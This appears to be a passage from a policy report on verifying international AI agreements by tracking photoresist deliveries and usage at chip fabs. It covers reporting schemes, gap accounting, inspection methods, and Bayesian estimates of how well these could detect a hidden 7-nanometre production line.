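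China's progress on the machine would therefore also help its resist makers. The Shenzhen team would probably still want imported resist at first. If both the scanner and the resist were new, engineers would struggle to tell which had caused a defect. Using a proven Japanese resist would leave fewer possible causes. Foreign orders might therefore be most revealing while the team is getting its first machine to work. Later, a domestic resist developed on that machine could replace the imports, and the orders would stop just as production grew.

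### The immersion route

For now, a hidden fab is more likely to use immersion scanners than EUV, and such a fab would never order EUV resist. SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips with immersion scanners, and Potkin reported in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that China now builds some of these scanners itself. Gilli and colleagues call the immersion method inefficient, hard to scale and increasingly uncompetitive at 5 nanometres and below. Those drawbacks give a company good reason to want EUV, but a government that needed only a few hundred thousand AI chips could accept them.

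A lack of EUV resist orders is therefore only weak evidence that there is no hidden line. If one hidden line in ten used EUV, and the earlier assumptions of 60% and 1% still held, finding no orders would lower the odds of a hidden line of any kind by only about 6%.

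## What photoresist suppliers could report under an AI agreement

Suppliers' sales records already contain most of the information missing from customs totals and export licences, and an AI agreement could require suppliers to share it. Several researchers have published plans for checking whether governments comply with such an agreement, and some of these plans cover chip materials.

### Chip inputs in the published proposals

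*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests searching import and export records for unexplained movements of AI hardware and raw materials. It notes that a state could evade this search by making its own chips or using older ones. Chips made at home never cross a border, but most of the advanced photoresist used to make them does. Tracking resist could therefore help detect domestic production, although customs codes are too broad for this purpose. The paper also suggests that inspectors estimate a fab's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Resist records could then be used to estimate how much of that capacity the fab was using.

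Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, comes closest to proposing a scheme for suppliers. Baker imagines an agreement that accounts for every advanced AI chip and describes how a state could make uncounted ones by under-reporting a known fab's output, hiding extra machines there or building a secret fab. At known fabs, inspectors would look for undeclared purchases of chipmaking materials. A secret fab would declare no purchases, so inspectors would have to examine suppliers' sales to find it.

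Three other proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that firms document each transfer and storage of chip components, and that inspectors audit fabs' inventories. They think fab inspections could begin within a year. They are less confident about tracking raw materials, because the materials may not be specific enough to AI, and rate it as moderately feasible after one to three years of work. That is a fair objection to tracking KrF resist, but it is weaker for a resist tuned for 7-nanometre chips.

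*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) also puts controls on chipmaking equipment and materials in its middle category of readiness. Its example of a material is silicon wafers, which fabs of every generation buy. An inspector would learn more about the kind of chip a fab was making from an order for immersion resist.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty. Under Article VI, a technical body would monitor AI chip fabs and "key inputs to chip production". Any fab the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The commentary gives EUV machines as an example of a key input, but a list containing only those machines would miss a 7-nanometre line that uses immersion scanners.

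These authors name raw materials, silicon wafers, clean-room components and EUV machines as chip inputs, but none of them lists photoresist. The MIRI proposals share authors, and Barnett also worked on the paper by Wasil and colleagues, so their similar treatment of chip inputs is not independent support for that approach. However, Scher and colleagues leave many definitions to annexes that negotiators would still have to write, and those annexes could list ArF immersion and EUV resist.

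*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on how states use their chips. It proposes asking data-centre suppliers for information that might reveal a hidden data centre, but only as a supplement to stronger methods. Photoresist suppliers' records should probably also be a supplement.

### What suppliers and fabs would declare

A reporting scheme for photoresist would need records from both ends of each delivery.

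| | Supplier declares | Fab declares |
|---|---|---|
| Grade | Product code and class, such as ArF immersion | Product codes in use |
| Batch | Batch number, expiry date and plant of origin | Batches received, used and discarded |
| Volume | Litres and number of bottles | Litres used, discarded and in stock |
| Consignee | The plant receiving the bottles, and the buyer if different | Date of receipt and place of storage |
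| Production | – | Wafer starts, coats per wafer and volume per coat |

The supplier would have to name the receiving plant as well as the buyer, since a head office may send what it buys on to another site. The report would also have to cover the supplier's subsidiaries, distributors and joint ventures, such as the one in Belgium. If the supplier and the fab both signed for each delivery, neither could change the record alone.

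The first report should cover the previous twelve months as well as current stocks, to catch any resist stockpiled just before the agreement began. Going back much further would add little, since a hidden fab would struggle to use resist that old.

Baker argues that declarations are useful even if a dishonest state files false figures, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. For example, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006. Syria later told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries use nuclear material peacefully, that the barite was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms. But the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA concluded was very likely a secret reactor. Ordinary trade records thus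 undermined Syria's account, although inspectors already had other reasons to suspect the building.

### Matching deliveries with wafer starts

Inspectors would keep a separate account for each fab and each product code. The gap is the resist that the fab cannot account for:

gap = opening stock + deliveries − closing stock − discarded resist − expected use

Expected use comes from the earlier formula, W × L × v × (1 + r). Suppose a declared 7-nanometre fab starts 17,000 wafers a month and uses 60 millilitres of immersion resist on each, as in the central case. Its quarterly account, combining all immersion products, might look like this.

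| Item | Litres |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,500 |
| Deliveries | + 3,500 |
| Closing stock | − 1,600 |
| Discarded | − 160 |
| Expected use for 51,000 wafers | − 3,060 |
| Gap | 180 |

A hidden line processing 1,000 wafers a month would use 180 litres of resist in a quarter, exactly the amount missing. But the declared fab would also have used that much extra if its nozzles dispensed 1.59 millilitres per coat instead of the declared 1.5. Inspectors could test this by collecting and measuring the liquid from a few nozzles.

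Better still, they could install counters. Baker suggests fitting instruments to chipmaking machines to monitor production. A sealed counter on each track's pumps would record every coat, so inspectors would no longer have to trust the fab's figures for wafers, layers and rework. The smaller measurement error could make a gap much stronger evidence of a hidden line. By the earlier formula for honest measurement errors, a gap of 180 litres would double the odds of a hidden line using that much resist if the typical error were 5%, but multiply them by about 75 if it were 2%.

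#### How often to check, and how large a gap matters

The IAEA checks most nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. If a wafer spends about three months in the fab, monthly resist accounts could reveal a gap before the first hidden chips were finished, but yearly accounts would come too late.

The IAEA also defines how much missing material is significant, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what it considers enough for one bomb. An AI agreement could set its threshold at the amount of resist needed to make 100,000 AI processors, about 330 litres in the central case. The hidden line in the example would reach that threshold in five and a half months. Critics of the IAEA say its amounts are several times too high, and a resist threshold could be too high as well. A fab with narrow nozzles and fewer coats might make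 the same number of processors with 67 litres.

#### Checking individual bottles

Inspectors could also choose bottles at random from the suppliers' records and ask to see them, as Baker proposes for AI chips. If a share m of the bottles is missing, the number they must choose to have a probability p of picking at least one missing bottle is

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − m)

By the low estimate, China's declared fabs use 162,000 litres of immersion resist a year, or about 43,000 one-gallon bottles. A hidden line of 10,000 wafers a month would need 4.4% of those bottles. If that share never reached the declared fabs, a sample of 51 bottles from the total would have a 90% chance of including at least one of the missing ones. For a line a tenth that size, the sample would have to be about 520 bottles to give the same chance.

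Checking delivered bottles works only while they should still be full, because a hidden line could use the resist and send the empties back to the declared fab. For some nuclear materials, the IAEA has facilities report each arrival and then hold the material for a set time, during which inspectors may visit at short notice. Fabs could hold new resist for a week in the same way. A state could still divert bottles after that week, so inspectors would need the counters as well.

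### What inspectors would do about a gap

Many gaps would have ordinary explanations, such as a leaking pump or a mistyped figure. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification. For a resist gap, the fab would explain the discrepancy and hand over its track logs and disposal records. If those didn't settle the matter, inspectors would visit at short notice to count bottles, measure nozzles and interview engineers. They could then require counters on every track, or extra checks on the missing product.

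The paper's harsher options include temporary pauses and partial penalties. Suppliers could withhold the next deliveries of the product in question. The fab could keep running on its stock for a while, so production would not stop at once. Suppliers should still withhold deliveries only late in the process, because a wrongly accused fab could lose far more than the missing resist was worth.

A state might refuse to answer. Syria and Iran both left some of the IAEA's questions about suspected sites unanswered. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council without proof of diversion if it cannot verify that the state is complying, although in practice it usually waits for clearer evidence. A resist agreement would need a similar rule, because otherwise a fab could avoid being reported by failing to produce its logs.

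The account would also show only that resist had gone missing, so inspectors would still have to trace it. The IAEA's original agreements concentrated on declared sites, and in the early 1990s Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons at secret ones. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that many states have since adopted. It lets inspectors visit almost any location, generally with 24 hours' notice, and makes states declare the other buildings on a nuclear site. The declaration rule would suit SMIC's two linked fabs, where resist could cross a bridge to a hidden line.

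### Keeping recipes confidential

Suppliers would want to keep their ingredients secret, and fabs would want to hide which resist they use on which layer. Inspectors don't need either piece of information. The supplier could register each product under a code, listing its class and the range of nodes it suits but not its formula. The fab would report how much of each coded product it uses in total, without listing the layers.

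A dishonest supplier could put advanced resist in a bottle labeled with an ordinary resist's product code. To prevent this, suppliers could deposit a sealed sample of each product with a laboratory both sides trust. Inspectors would occasionally take a little resist from a fab, and the laboratory would tell them only whether it matched the sample.

The accounts could also stay private. Baker and colleagues describe computers that both sides have secured, so that a lot of information can go in but very little can come out. These are meant for checking AI models, which is much harder than checking a resist account. For photoresist, an ordinary computer in a jointly guarded room might be enough. It could report either that a product was within its limits or the size of the gap, and inspectors would see the full record only if there was a gap. It should also add up the small surpluses at all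 of a country's fabs, because a state could otherwise take a little resist from each unnoticed.

### Why suppliers and Japan might take part

Reporting would add little work for suppliers, since they already record what they sell and to whom. Suppliers would worry more about losing Chinese customers. A reporting requirement would remove that risk only if it covered Chinese suppliers too. Otherwise, fabs that disliked the scrutiny would have another reason to buy Chinese resist.

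Reporting would also be better for the Japanese companies than an embargo, which would end their Chinese sales. A supplier might still leave out a few deliveries to please an important customer, but the fab's signed receipts would contradict its report unless the supplier and the fab were cheating together.

Japan already has laws that let it ask exporters about end users, as it did for exports to South Korea, but it would have to extend the rules to ArF resist. It might hesitate because sharing the records could invite Chinese retaliation, and Chinese inspectors at a Japanese resist plant might learn things that would help China's own resist makers.

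China would have little reason to trust reports that came only from Japan, an American ally. Baker and colleagues mention that a verification office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. People from countries without an advanced resist industry could also read the suppliers' ledgers, which might make the scheme acceptable to both governments.

China would want the same information about fabs in the United States, its main partner in the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. TOK and the American company Qnity both make photoresist in the United States, so a hidden fab there, like one in China, might not need to import any.

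### A supplier under the suspected state's control

A Chinese resist maker could be ordered to supply a hidden line and falsify its books. Even companies with less than 1% of the Chinese ArF market may sell enough resist for a small line. Inspectors would therefore have to treat the resist maker's plant as a declared facility, with records of the ingredients that arrive and the bottles that leave.

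Baker's hypothetical system includes cameras at some highly concentrated suppliers, and perhaps continuous monitoring of everything that leaves. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored exits this way at a few missile factories, where up to 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and checked anything large enough to hold a banned missile. Monitors at a resist plant would have to search every car, because a bottle of resist fits in a rucksack. The United States and Russia later left this kind of monitoring out of the New START treaty, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

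The state could also build a secret resist plant. The smaller hidden line needs only 720 litres a year, which a pilot plant could make in a few batches. Such a plant would be much harder to spot than a fab. Inspectors would then have to rely on employees willing to talk, purchases of unusual ingredients, or some other way of finding the chip line.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances AI chip manufacturing. That could cover a new resist for 7-nanometre chips, but a company could do much of the same work while developing a product for 28-nanometre chips, which would presumably remain legal.

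### How much a gap would change the odds

An example with invented numbers can show how useful these records could be. Suppose inspectors think there is a 5% chance that a country has a hidden 7-nanometre line. They would find an unexplained gap 60% of the time if the line exists, and 10% of the time if it doesn't, because of mistakes and poor records. This false-alarm rate is ten times the one assumed for EUV resist, which has far fewer legitimate users in China.

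Now imagine 1,000 countries in this position. Fifty have a hidden line, and 30 of those show a gap. Of the other 950, 95 show one too. Only 30 of the 125 gaps therefore come from a hidden line, or 24%:

0.05 × 0.60 ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 24%

If the state can use domestic resist, the chance of seeing a gap might fall from 60% to 35%. A gap would then raise the probability of an undeclared line from 5% to only 16%, because a larger share of gaps would be false alarms. Finding no gap would be weak reassurance in either case, since it would lower the probability from 5% to 2.3% if the line relied on imports and to 3.7% if domestic resist was available.

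The starting estimate matters just as much.

| Probability before checking | Gap found, imported resist | Gap found, domestic resist available | No gap, imported resist | No gap, domestic resist available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 24% | 16% | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 60% | 47% | 10% | 15% |

Asking the fab for an explanation would strengthen the evidence. If an honest fab can explain 80% of its gaps and a cheating fab can invent a convincing story for only 20%, an unexplained gap would raise the probability of cheating from 5% to 56%, or to 42% if domestic resist is available. Most of the benefit comes from clearing innocent fabs. If a cheating fab could explain its gaps as well as an honest one, asking would add no evidence.

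### Treating resist data as a lead

A gap would justify a closer look but not a public accusation, because with a 24% chance of a hidden production line, an innocent explanation is still more likely. The history of nuclear inspections suggests that such leads matter.

Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated secret nuclear sites: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. Tips from national intelligence agencies were the main or only reason it investigated the first three. It investigated Iraq under special powers that the Security Council had granted after the Gulf War. Its routine checks of declared material did not prompt any of the four investigations.

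The four cases are a small sample, and they include only facilities that someone found. Almost all of these countries also had no Additional Protocol in force, so the IAEA had weaker powers there than it has in many countries today. The Iranian case is also disputed. Many people credit a dissident group with revealing the first sites, but Baker finds the argument for an earlier American tip compelling. Even so, these cases are a reason not to rely on accounts from declared fabs alone. Baker found no state that had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards. The states that cheated used secret facilities instead, and a state facing strict accounts of Japanese resist might turn to a secret domestic supply.

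Intelligence agencies already monitor trade in nuclear equipment, and they could use resist records in the same way. However, the tips in the nuclear cases often pointed to particular sites, while a resist gap would usually point only to the fab that had lost the material. An agency could compare the gap with satellite images, electricity use and reports from employees. Suppose it then found a suspicious building near the fab, and such a find was five times as likely with a hidden line as without one. If the two clues were independent, the probability of a hidden line would rise from 24% to 61%, and inspectors would know which building to visit.
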